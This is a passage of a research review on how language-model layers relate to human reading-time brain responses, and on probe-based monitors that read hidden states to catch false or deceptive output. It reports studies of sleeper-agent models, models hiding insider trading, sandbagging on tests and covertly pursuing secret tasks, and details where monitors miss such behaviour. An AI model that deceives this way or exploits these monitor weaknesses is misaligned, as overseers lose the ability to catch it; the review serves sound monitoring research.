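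Across all 15,833 combinations of dataset, model, layer and lens, the N400 and Maze results tended to match later layers than gaze duration did (p < 0.001). But those combinations come from only 15 human datasets, so they are far from independent. In an exploratory analysis, the pattern did not extend to the P600, which comes later than the N400 and so should match even later layers if layer order tracked processing time.

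A layer may match a human measure because both depend on context to a similar degree, rather than because of timing. Kuribayashi and colleagues found that surprisal from early layers resembles the output of a model that sees only the previous word, while later layers use more context. The Maze task also requires more use of context than ordinary reading does.

Surprisal is also computed at the wrong token for comparing onsets. A model predicts a word from the hidden state at the token before it, so no layer in the table has processed the word itself, while the N400 is a response to that word. The results show how well each layer predicts the next word, but not at which layer a model responds to the word once it has arrived.

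Comparisons with brain recordings can avoid that problem. *Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding* (2026) used Whisper, a speech recognition model, to predict signals from electrodes placed directly on the brain while people listened to speech. Early layers predicted the signals best before and around the start of a word, and middle layers predicted them best afterwards. Layer depth therefore corresponded to time, but the paper attributes this to the timing of acoustic processing, and acoustic processing is very different from judging whether a claim is true.

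*Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading* (2026) reports that information about single words in the EEG best matched early layers, while information about the passage best matched deeper ones. This sorts layers by the kind of information they contain. The two kinds don't divide neatly into earlier and later moments, because a decoder limited to half a second of EEG could still pick up some information about the passage.

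### One number for two components

In *On the limits of LLM surprisal as a functional explanation*, Krieger, Brouwer and colleagues (2025) tested surprisal from three German models against three ERP experiments and found that it captured neither the N400 nor the P600 consistently. If it had explained both, it would have given models and people a common scale.

The restaurant sentences show why, since "menu" produced a P600 but no larger N400 when the man had left. A single measure of how surprising the word is can't match both results, because it would have to be the same whether he had entered or left to match the N400, but higher after he had left to match the P600.

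For the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, "menu" was more surprising after the man had left, which predicted an N400 effect that people didn't show. For the smallest, with 176 million, the word was about equally surprising in both stories. This matched the lack of an N400 effect in people, apparently because the model relied on the association between restaurants and menus. None of the three models adequately reproduced the P600.

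An experiment with three graded versions of a sentence gave a similar result. People first read a passage that kept mentioning a tourist. Their P600 was smallest when the next sentence had someone dismiss the tourist, larger when someone weighed the tourist, and largest when someone signed the tourist. Surprisal separated "dismiss" from the other two verbs but did not separate "weigh" from "sign".

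Krieger and colleagues suggest that early layers might match the N400 and late layers the P600, and that researchers could test this with the tuned lens. The results of Kuribayashi and colleagues only partly support this idea, since middle or late layers fit the data best in most of their N400 datasets.

Another solution divides surprisal without using layers at all. Li and Futrell (2024), in *Decomposition of surprisal*, propose that a reader first forms a shallow impression of a word, which may be wrong, and then a complete one. With $c$ as the context and $x$ as the word,

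$$-\log p(x \mid c) = A + B$$

Here $A$ is the surprisal of the shallow impression, which predicts the N400, and $B$ is the remainder, which predicts the P600. If a storyteller turns an incident into "an amusing antidote", a reader may briefly register "anecdote". If the word's total surprisal were 12 bits and the shallow impression accounted for 3, $B$ would be 9 bits. "Hearse" doesn't resemble a plausible word in this way, so $A$ accounts for more of its surprisal.

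The model reproduced the main ERP patterns in several published experiments. The restaurant sentences would be a hard test for it, because it's hard to think of a plausible word close to "menu" in form or meaning that a reader could mistake it for. Still, the model has two stages of processing that aren't defined by depth, so a good account of the N400 and P600 doesn't have to assign them to different layers.

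### Predicting how people answer

Hu and colleagues make a more modest comparison in their second experiment, testing whether a model's path through the layers helps predict how people respond, without matching individual layers to specific times. In one task, 56 people typed the capitals of countries and US states. In another, 41 people chose between two cities. The researchers also used existing data on syllogisms, recognising distorted images, and classifying animals. In the animal task, 108 people moved a computer mouse towards a category such as "fish" or "mammal".

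A model might end with the same preference for the right answer on two questions, but favour that answer from layer 5 on the first and only from layer 25 on the second. The later layer is a reason to expect people to find the second question harder, and it can't be seen in the final output. Hu and colleagues first predicted human responses from four measures of the final output, such as the probability of the correct answer, then added one layer-wise measure at a time. The layer-wise measures included the time to decision and sums of a model's confidence across layers.

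Many of the added measures improved predictions of accuracy, response time and other signs of difficulty, such as how often people pressed backspace. This also held when the starting measures came from the middle layer. Other combinations explained almost nothing. Larger models tended to be better than small ones at predicting how people chose capitals and judged syllogisms, but worse at predicting how they classified animals.

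This is good evidence that the layers contain information about what people find difficult that the final output lacks. It doesn't require the model and people to go through similar stages, since an unfamiliar country could delay a model's preference and slow people down for unrelated reasons.

### Anomaly and falsehood inside a model

Comparing models with ERPs also requires knowing whether a model has separate signals for nonsense and falsehood. Output probabilities are a poor guide to this. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues found conditions in which every model they tested did worse than chance at ranking unlikely events above impossible ones. The models assigned a higher probability to a car getting a parking ticket from "the brake" than from an unlikely but possible source, probably because brakes are associated with cars.

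A model's hidden states may track plausibility better than the probabilities it gives to sentences. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' internal representations reflect people's judgements of how plausible an event is. A model could therefore represent an event as impossible and still give a high probability to the sentence describing it.

*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) studied how Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model, represents contradictions and paradoxes. Lee wrote 85 prompts based on 17 cases, such as a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle. Each case had four versions of the problem and one coherent control, in this example a square drawn inside a circle. The model had to label every statement as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined.

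The model labeled 58 of the 85 statements as paradoxes, including half of the contradictions and 8 of the 17 coherent controls. It seems to have detected that something was wrong more readily than it identified the problem. A probe for coherence, tested on held-out cases, started at chance (a balanced accuracy of 0.50) and peaked at 0.79 at layer 18. Classifiers given only the words or the length reached at most 0.54.

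Layer 18 is 53% of the way through the model, close to where other studies read the truth of recalled claims most accurately. The two signals could still be different, since these 85 prompts include no ordinary falsehoods such as a wrong capital. The probe also read the token just before the model's answer, where the model's own verdict could be read with a balanced accuracy of 0.92 at layer 17. That figure is unstable because only 12 of the model's answers were "coherent".

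Marks and Tegmark found that a direction derived from likely and unlikely text also shifted LLaMA-2-13B's labeling of claims as true or false, though less than directions derived from facts did. This suggests that the signals for plausibility and truth overlap but aren't identical, at least in that model. A late "anomaly" signal and an early "truth" signal may therefore be partly the same signal, measured with different sentences.

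### Why a layer is not a moment

Converting layers to milliseconds at a fixed rate produces absurd results. If layer 22 of Phi-2 corresponds to 400 ms, each layer takes about 18 ms. Layer 4, where the city probe works in a model of the same depth, would fall at 73 ms, far earlier than any of the effects of truth in humans. The last layer, 32, would fall at 582 ms, before the P600 begins. Letting the time per layer vary would avoid this, but a conversion with enough freedom could fit almost any pair of curves.

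A model also has a fixed number of layers, while a person can take longer over a hard claim. Within a pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so layer 20 can't send a correction back to layer 10. The brain, however, has many connections from later areas to earlier ones. If the P600 reflects readers going back over a sentence, it has no exact counterpart in a single pass.

Work done in advance can affect response times and layers differently. A person who has worked out that 37 + 15 is 52 before seeing the "51" in "37 + 15 = 51" can use that answer at once. If a model computed the 52 in layer 20 at an earlier token, the state over "51" can't use it before layer 21. So preparation speeds up a person's response but may not lower the layer at which the model detects the error.

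The measurement methods also differ. Probes can pick up information that the model never uses, so they tend to give early estimates of when a claim is settled. ERPs tend to give late estimates, because averaging the voltage can hide responses whose timing varies. A fairer comparison would train decoders on the EEG as well.

### Giving people and models the same items

Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou call for recordings of people and models on identical sentences. To bear on truth, such an experiment would need anomalies, false facts and failed inferences that end in the same words:

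| Kind of item | Ending fits | Ending doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | On Friday the tourists visited Paris. | On Friday the cook peeled Paris. |
| Fact | The capital of France is Paris. | The capital of Italy is Paris. |
| Inference | Omar is in Paris and Ida is in Rome. Lena is with Omar, so Lena is in Paris. | Omar is in Paris and Ida is in Rome. Lena is with Ida, so Lena is in Paris. |

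A second set would end the facts and inferences with "Rome", so that neither the beginning nor the last word alone determines the answer. For the same reason, the researchers should match the anomalies with sentences such as "the cook peeled potatoes" and "the tourists visited potatoes". Negated facts would separate the effect of truth from the effect of matching names. The researchers should also measure how predictable each ending is, for people and for the model.

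People would read the items while their EEG is recorded, some only to understand them and others to judge whether they are true. The models would get the items with and without a question about their truth, since asking for a verdict can change the results for both people and models. The researchers would train the same type of classifier, with the same number of inputs, on the EEG at each moment and on the hidden states at each layer, and test both on new items.

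The comparison should use order instead of a conversion rate between layers and milliseconds. If layers correspond to stages, the three kinds of violation should become readable in the same order in people and in models of different depths. Within each kind, the items that people detect late should be the ones models detect late, after controlling for length and predictability. A classifier trained on anomalies should transfer to false facts either in both people and models or in neither.

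Adding a pause before the last word, so that people have time to finish the inference, would be a stricter test of whether layers correspond to milliseconds. Filler tokens in the same place give a model more positions but no extra layers. If the pause makes the human response start earlier but the model's onset stays at the same layer, then depth doesn't track human time for inferred claims, even if the three kinds of claim come in the same order in people and the model.

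## What the timing means for monitors that read internal states

Developers choose which layers a monitor reads before they know what claims the model will make. If the model judges some kinds of claims later than others, a layer that works well for one kind may reveal nothing about another, and the monitor will miss errors in the second kind without any sign that something is wrong.

### How a monitor raises a flag

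A monitor reuses hidden states that the model computes anyway. During a forward pass, software copies these states at chosen layers and tokens, and a probe turns them into scores. If the monitor reads several tokens, it pools their scores into one. A score above a threshold raises a flag. The developer decides what a flag triggers, such as blocking the reply or passing the conversation to a person or a second model.

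Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents*, an early post on the method, describes each detector by its model, its layer, and separate labelled datasets for fitting and testing the probe. Its main results come from the middle layer of a model trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt.

Google now runs such probes in the Gemini models it offers to users. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, explain how they developed them. The probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks, so they are evidence about the engineering of monitors and not about truth. They read one layer from the middle of the model, at every token of the prompt. The simplest version averages the scores of all $n$ tokens and raises a flag if

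$$\sigma\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot h_j + b\right) > \tau$$

where $h_j$ is the hidden state at token $j$, $b$ is a constant and $\tau$ is the threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless requests. Because attacks are rare, Kramár and colleagues gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary requests ten times the weight of the rate of missed attacks.

### A probe for deceptive intent

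The standard example of a deception monitor is the probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then gave it the same factual statement to "say" in both cases. They trained the probe on the hidden states over the statement to distinguish the two instructions.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) left out the last five tokens of each statement when training their probe. The probe therefore reads the model's states over "The blue whale is the", before the model has committed to "largest" or "smallest". It can learn only how the instruction has changed those states, not whether the statement is true.

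The probe did well on situations very different from its training data, with AUROCs above 0.96 when a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a test. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) calls this kind of deception spontaneous because the model had no instruction to lie. But the probe also flagged fiction, role-play and some completely honest replies.

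Because this training method takes the label from a word in the instruction, which the model reads before the statement begins, the probe can succeed in layers where the model has not yet judged the statement. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, rebuilt the probe in Llama-3.3-70B. Their usual rule, taking the earliest layer with the best score on held-out training data, would have selected layer 4 of 80. For a second probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, derived from the answers "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?", it would have selected layer 5. Von Klinski and colleagues instead chose the layers using a separate set of deceptive role-plays and got layers 22 and 36.

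Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B with different combinations of instructions, facts, tokens and layers, then calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained. The pair of instructions accounted for 70.6%, the layer for 2.7%, the facts for 2.5% and the choice of tokens for 0.6%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions explained 71.0% and the layer 5.8%.

The choice of layer may still matter, because the comparison in Gemma covered only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, between about 48% and 74% depth. A choice can explain little of the variation when all the options are reasonable, and the result would be unlikely to hold if layer 4 were included. The probes also detect the effect of an instruction, which should depend less on depth than the outcome of a calculation does.

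The instructions matter a great deal, though. On a test that pressures models to contradict facts they have learned, the default probe had an AUROC of 0.374, worse than guessing. Instructions about lying under pressure raised it to 0.697. Across ten datasets, the average AUROC was 0.689 with the default instructions, 0.721 with the best single alternative and 0.797 with the best alternative for each dataset. The last figure is optimistic because Natarajan and colleagues picked those probes after seeing the results.

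A probe that is good at detecting deceptive instructions may still not detect lies. Jayabahu tested such probes on the model's own answers in the game with allies and rivals, and they didn't consistently score false answers higher than true ones.

### Reading too early or too late

A monitor placed at the layer that best separates true from false statements in one task may work poorly on another. In LLaMA3-8B, Bürger and colleagues found true and false statements furthest apart at layer 12. At the same layer of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, Poulis and colleagues could barely separate true from false single-operation sums. They also found that the layer where true and false statements differ most, relative to the spread within each group, varies by task.

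Moving the monitor to a deeper layer solves only part of the problem. At layer 25, a probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. So layer 25 did contain the signal, but the first probe had learned the wrong direction for it. A monitor for inferred claims therefore needs inferred claims in its training data as well as a suitable layer.

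If a probe is trained only on honest answers, then in the last layers it may detect the answer the model is about to give instead of the truth. A monitor that reads those layers therefore also needs correctly labelled false answers in its training data.

A monitor can also read the right layer at the wrong token. When a model works something out in writing, as with the graduate-level science questions in *Reasoning Theater*, a monitor that reads only the end of the prompt can miss the conclusion.

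Some monitors add a question after the model has replied. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) add one such as "Did you respond truthfully?", along with both possible answers, "Yes" and "No". The monitor's score is the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers. Taking the difference cancels anything about the conversation that raises or lowers both scores equally.

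The added question gives the model more tokens but no more layers, so a monitor that reads layer 12 still reads too early if the model doesn't settle whether a sum is correct until layer 20. Reasoning the model has already written can help, but only if it remains in the conversation.

The chat templates for Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 models remove earlier reasoning by default, so the hidden states over an added question can't draw on it. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the effect with exam questions that a model had answered the same way in all ten runs before a hint pushed it towards another answer. Keeping the reasoning raised every AUROC in the Nemotron-3 and Kimi K3 models. But the reasoning sometimes mentioned the hint, so the probes may have relied on that admission rather than on a judgment the model completed while writing.

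### What an AUROC means for the detection rate

AUROC doesn't tell a developer how many false claims a monitor will catch, because that depends on how many false alarms the developer accepts. The following calculation is an illustration, which assumes that the suspicion scores of true and false claims follow normal distributions with equal variance. If the two averages are $d$ standard deviations apart, the difference between the scores of a random false claim and a random true one has a mean of $d$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. Therefore

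$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad d = \sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. To flag only 5% of true claims, the threshold has to be 1.645 standard deviations above their average. The share of false claims above it is

$$\text{detection rate} = \Phi(d - 1.645)$$

For single sums at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC is about 0.65. This gives $d = 1.414 \times 0.385 = 0.545$ and a detection rate of $\Phi(-1.10)$, or about 14%. With an AUROC of 0.95, $d$ is 2.326 and the detection rate is $\Phi(0.68)$, or about 75%. The same formula, with a threshold of 2.326, gives the rates for 1% false alarms:

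| AUROC | Detected at 5% false alarms | Detected at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 14% | 4% |
| 0.75 | 24% | 9% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 83% |

Suppose a model makes 10,000 claims and 100 of them are false. A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate flags 495 of the true claims. If its AUROC is 0.65, it also flags 14 of the false claims, so fewer than 3% of its flags are correct. If its AUROC is 0.95, it flags 75 of the false claims, and 13% of its flags are correct. Lowering the false-alarm rate of this second monitor to 1% raises the share of correct flags to about a third, but it then misses half of the false claims.

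Real scores can differ greatly from this pattern. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. Their probe separated these false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.997 and caught 94% of them at a false-alarm rate of 2%, close to the 97% that the formula predicts. With customers on a free plan, the model behaved normally but gave the same denials. The AUROC for those denials was 0.75. The formula predicts a detection rate of 14% at that AUROC, but the probe flagged only 2%, no more than its false-alarm rate. The model may not treat those denials as lies, so the low rate isn't necessarily a fault. Still, a probe with a respectable AUROC can do no better than guessing at the threshold a developer would use.

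### Which layers work best

The best direct test of different depths doesn't support a simple rule that recalled claims are always readable in the middle layers and inferred claims later, which would have let developers assign a layer to each. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (August 2026) describes a detector that picks the correct answer from a list of candidates. One part of the detector tracks the changes between layers, as Damirchi and colleagues do, and two others read the hidden states themselves.

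The study varied which layers of Llama-3.1-8B those two parts could read. On benchmarks of science and common-sense reasoning, the detector picked the right answer this often on average:

| Layers available | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Early third | 63.7% |
| Middle third | 75.6% |
| Late third | 69.5% |
| All 32 | 74.0% |

Six layers from the middle third did slightly better than all 32, but on factual statements, reading all layers gave the best average, 63.7%. A linear classifier trained separately on each set of facts still did best at layers 12 to 16, so facts were most readable around the middle in that model too. The extra layers may help a detector trained on one kind of question work on another.

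The component that tracks changes between layers used every layer in all versions of the detector, so the differences between versions are probably smaller than they would be for a detector confined to one region. Many of the "reasoning" questions also need little more than common sense, so the last third of the layers might do better on arithmetic or long deductions. Choosing the best of several candidates is also easier than judging a single claim, as a monitor must, because the best candidate can still score too low to pass a fixed threshold.

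A probe isn't always worth having. On three of the four factual tests, choosing the candidate to which the model gave the highest probability beat the detector by 5 to 14 percentage points, but the detector was far better on the reasoning benchmarks.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, follow the path through the layers after each step of a model's written reasoning. They average the hidden states of all tokens in the step, separately at each layer, and measure how the average changes from one layer to the next. One of their two measures is the angle between neighbouring layers, divided by the angle between the first and last layers they read:

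$$\hat{\alpha}^{(\ell)} = \frac{\angle\left(h^{(\ell)}, h^{(\ell+1)}\right)}{\angle\left(h^{(\text{first})}, h^{(\text{last})}\right)}$$

If a state turns 10 degrees three times in the same direction, the net turn is 30 degrees and the ratio of each turn to the net turn is 0.33. If it turns 30 degrees one way, 30 degrees back and 30 degrees the first way again, the net turn is still 30 degrees but each ratio is 1. The other measure makes the same comparison for distances. Zhao and colleagues found that steps with factual errors followed less steady paths, especially in the middle and late layers, even among steps of similar length and layout.

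They trained a small neural network on these measures, using layers 7 to 25 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and layers 6 to 31 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. For comparison, they used an earlier probe that joins the states of all layers into one long vector. These are the AUROCs for detecting a step with an error:

| Model | Questions | Path between layers | All layers joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Medical exam | 0.739 | 0.735 |
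| Qwen2.5-7B | Biology | 0.727 | 0.679 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Medical exam | 0.753 | 0.743 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Biology | 0.793 | 0.741 |

The two methods are nearly equal on medical questions like those in the training data, but the path is better on biology questions, which were in neither probe's training data. Neither result compares the path with a single well-chosen layer, so the results don't show that errors are easier to detect across layers than within one.

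Whether a weak monitor is acceptable depends on what happens after it flags a step. With AUROCs around 0.75, the method would be a poor basis for blocking answers. When Qwen2.5-7B answered medical questions, it caught 86% of the faulty steps, but only half of the steps it flagged were faulty. Zhao and colleagues use the method to decide when the model should look something up, so a false alarm leads to one unnecessary search. Their system matched the accuracy of searching after every step with 72% fewer searches.

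### One layer or several

Saving computation in the probe is not a strong reason to read only one layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe needs 4,096 multiplications per token to read one layer and about 25,000 to read six, while the model itself needs roughly eight billion. Kramár and colleagues estimate that running their probes costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model read the same prompts.

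Storing the training data takes more resources. At two bytes per number, the hidden states of one layer in Llama-3.1-8B take up about 8 kilobytes per token. A million-token prompt would need about 8 gigabytes for one layer, 49 for six and 262 for all 32. Even with one layer, Kramár and colleagues couldn't fit all their long prompts into their processors' memory, and training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

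Reading more tokens can also create false alarms. If a monitor averages over a long prompt, a short attack hardly changes the score. If it takes the highest score anywhere in the prompt, it has more chances to be wrong. Suppose that each stretch of text has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm. A prompt with 1,000 such stretches would raise one 0.1% of the time, and a prompt with 900,000 would do so 59% of the time if the chances were independent. Kramár and colleagues found both problems in prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens:

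| How the probe combines tokens | Attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens, linear probe | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weights over all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Learned weights in training, highest scores in use | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest scores in both training and use | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest weighted average over ten neighbouring tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

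All of these probes read the same layer, so how a monitor pools tokens can matter more than which layer it reads, within a reasonable range. The last method avoids both extremes, and Kramár and colleagues selected it for further tests. They trained all five only on short prompts.

Reading several layers has a similar drawback, because a probe with more inputs has more opportunities to learn a surface cue. Only a larger and more varied dataset can reliably prevent this. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* found that full hidden states reveal more about an answer's wording than the changes between layers do. The paper therefore limits what its detector can read, which may be one reason six layers did better than 32.

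Hollinsworth and colleagues provide the best evidence for reading several layers and tokens, partly because they studied far larger models than most work on truth probes does, including Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters. They trained probes on about 153,000 conversations labelled by whether the last reply contains a falsehood. All four probes read six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. Two score each layer separately at a single token and average the results. The other two combine information across both layers and tokens.

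The probes were tested on AI agents that had to complete an ordinary task while secretly pursuing another one. In the larger Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 models, all four kinds of probe had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other. In Kimi K3, the two kinds that combine layers and tokens reached 0.98, while the two simpler kinds reached 0.94 and 0.89. Kimi K3 was also used as a monitor that read the transcript without the agent's reasoning. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe for Qwen3.5 flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after an agent had begun its secret task than this monitor did.

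All four probes read the same six layers, so these results can't show how much better reading six layers is than reading one. In Kimi K3, the advantage may come from reading more tokens. Spreading the layers from 30% to 90% of the model's depth is still a sensible precaution, because that range covers the depths at which both recalled and inferred claims become readable in smaller models. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a 2026 paper on production safeguards at Anthropic, also combines layers, by joining their states into one input.

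One middle layer is probably enough for a monitor that only checks simple facts or detects the effect of an instruction. A monitor for claims that require calculation should also read at least one later layer, which adds little work once the training data exists. Developers can keep false alarms down by using a more expensive check only when the probe is uncertain. Kramár and colleagues passed about 8% of prompts from their probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer weighted errors than either alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of sending every prompt to Flash, although the error bars were wide.

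### Validating a monitor

A developer should begin with test claims that need different numbers of steps, from a single fact to sums with one, two and three operations. Each set should contain as many true claims as false ones, in both plain and negated form. The probe's training data should also include claims that need several steps.

The tests also need cases in which the true answer isn't the expected one. Von Klinski and colleagues built two useful kinds. In one, a prompt tells the model to be a flat-earther, a medieval physician or another character with false beliefs, and the reply that follows is either the character's false answer or the correct one. In the other, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)" and "[11]", so the correct answer breaks the formatting rule. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B:

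| What the probe learned from | Character's answers against an ordinary assistant's | Both answers after the character's prompt | Correct answer breaks the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and deceptive instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| The same kind of statements, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

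In the first column, every false answer follows a character's prompt and every correct one follows an ordinary prompt, so a probe can score well by detecting which prompt was used. The second column removes this shortcut and shows that two of the probes relied on it. The third shows that even the probe trained on plain statements can track obedience instead of truth. Von Klinski and colleagues designed the last probe to avoid this mistake, so its perfect score in the third column is expected, and its result in the second is more impressive. No fixed set of tests is complete. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the formatting test and two similar ones, but scored 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

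The next step is to measure every test at every layer, with the false-alarm rate held constant. Here are invented detection rates at 5% false alarms, for probes at four layers of a 32-layer model:

| False claims | Layer 6 | Layer 14 | Layer 22 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 90% | 95% | 94% | 92% |
| Recalled, with "not" | 1% | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| One-step sums | 6% | 18% | 80% | 82% |
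| Two-step sums | 5% | 7% | 34% | 37% |
| False answers that the prompt asks for | 70% | 85% | 76% | 3% |

Plain recalled claims alone would favour layer 14, where the monitor would miss most of the faulty sums. A safer rule is to choose the layer with the best result on its worst test. With $D_k(\ell)$ as the detection rate at layer $\ell$ on test $k$,

$$\ell^{*} = \arg\max_{\ell}\, \min_{k} D_k(\ell)$$

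which gives layer 22. The same rule works for combinations of layers, as long as the developer makes the choice on one part of the data and reports the results on another.

The two-step sums remain a problem at every layer because the model may not finish checking them within one pass, as with the small models that compared two written results before they had computed the right one. The developer can test this by asking the model for a verdict directly and again after it has written out its reasoning. If the model answers correctly only the second time, the monitor should read the states after the reasoning, with the reasoning still in the conversation.

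For false answers, Jayabahu recommends applying one fixed probe to both honest and deceptive conversations and reporting its scores next to those of probes retrained for each condition. Otherwise, a change in the probe can be mistaken for a change in the model. Jayabahu also recommends reporting separately, for each true answer, how reliably the model lies, because a model that always tells rivals "0" gives a false answer half the time without using the truth.

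Finally, the developer has to set the threshold on ordinary conversations that aren't used in the test. Hollinsworth and colleagues set theirs on the same harmless steps they used to report results. This fixed the reported false-alarm rate at 1%, and the rate in use could be higher. They warn that false alarms may be a problem in realistic deployments. Measuring such a low rate also takes a lot of data. An observed rate of 1% has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points with 1,000 harmless conversations and about 0.2 with 10,000.
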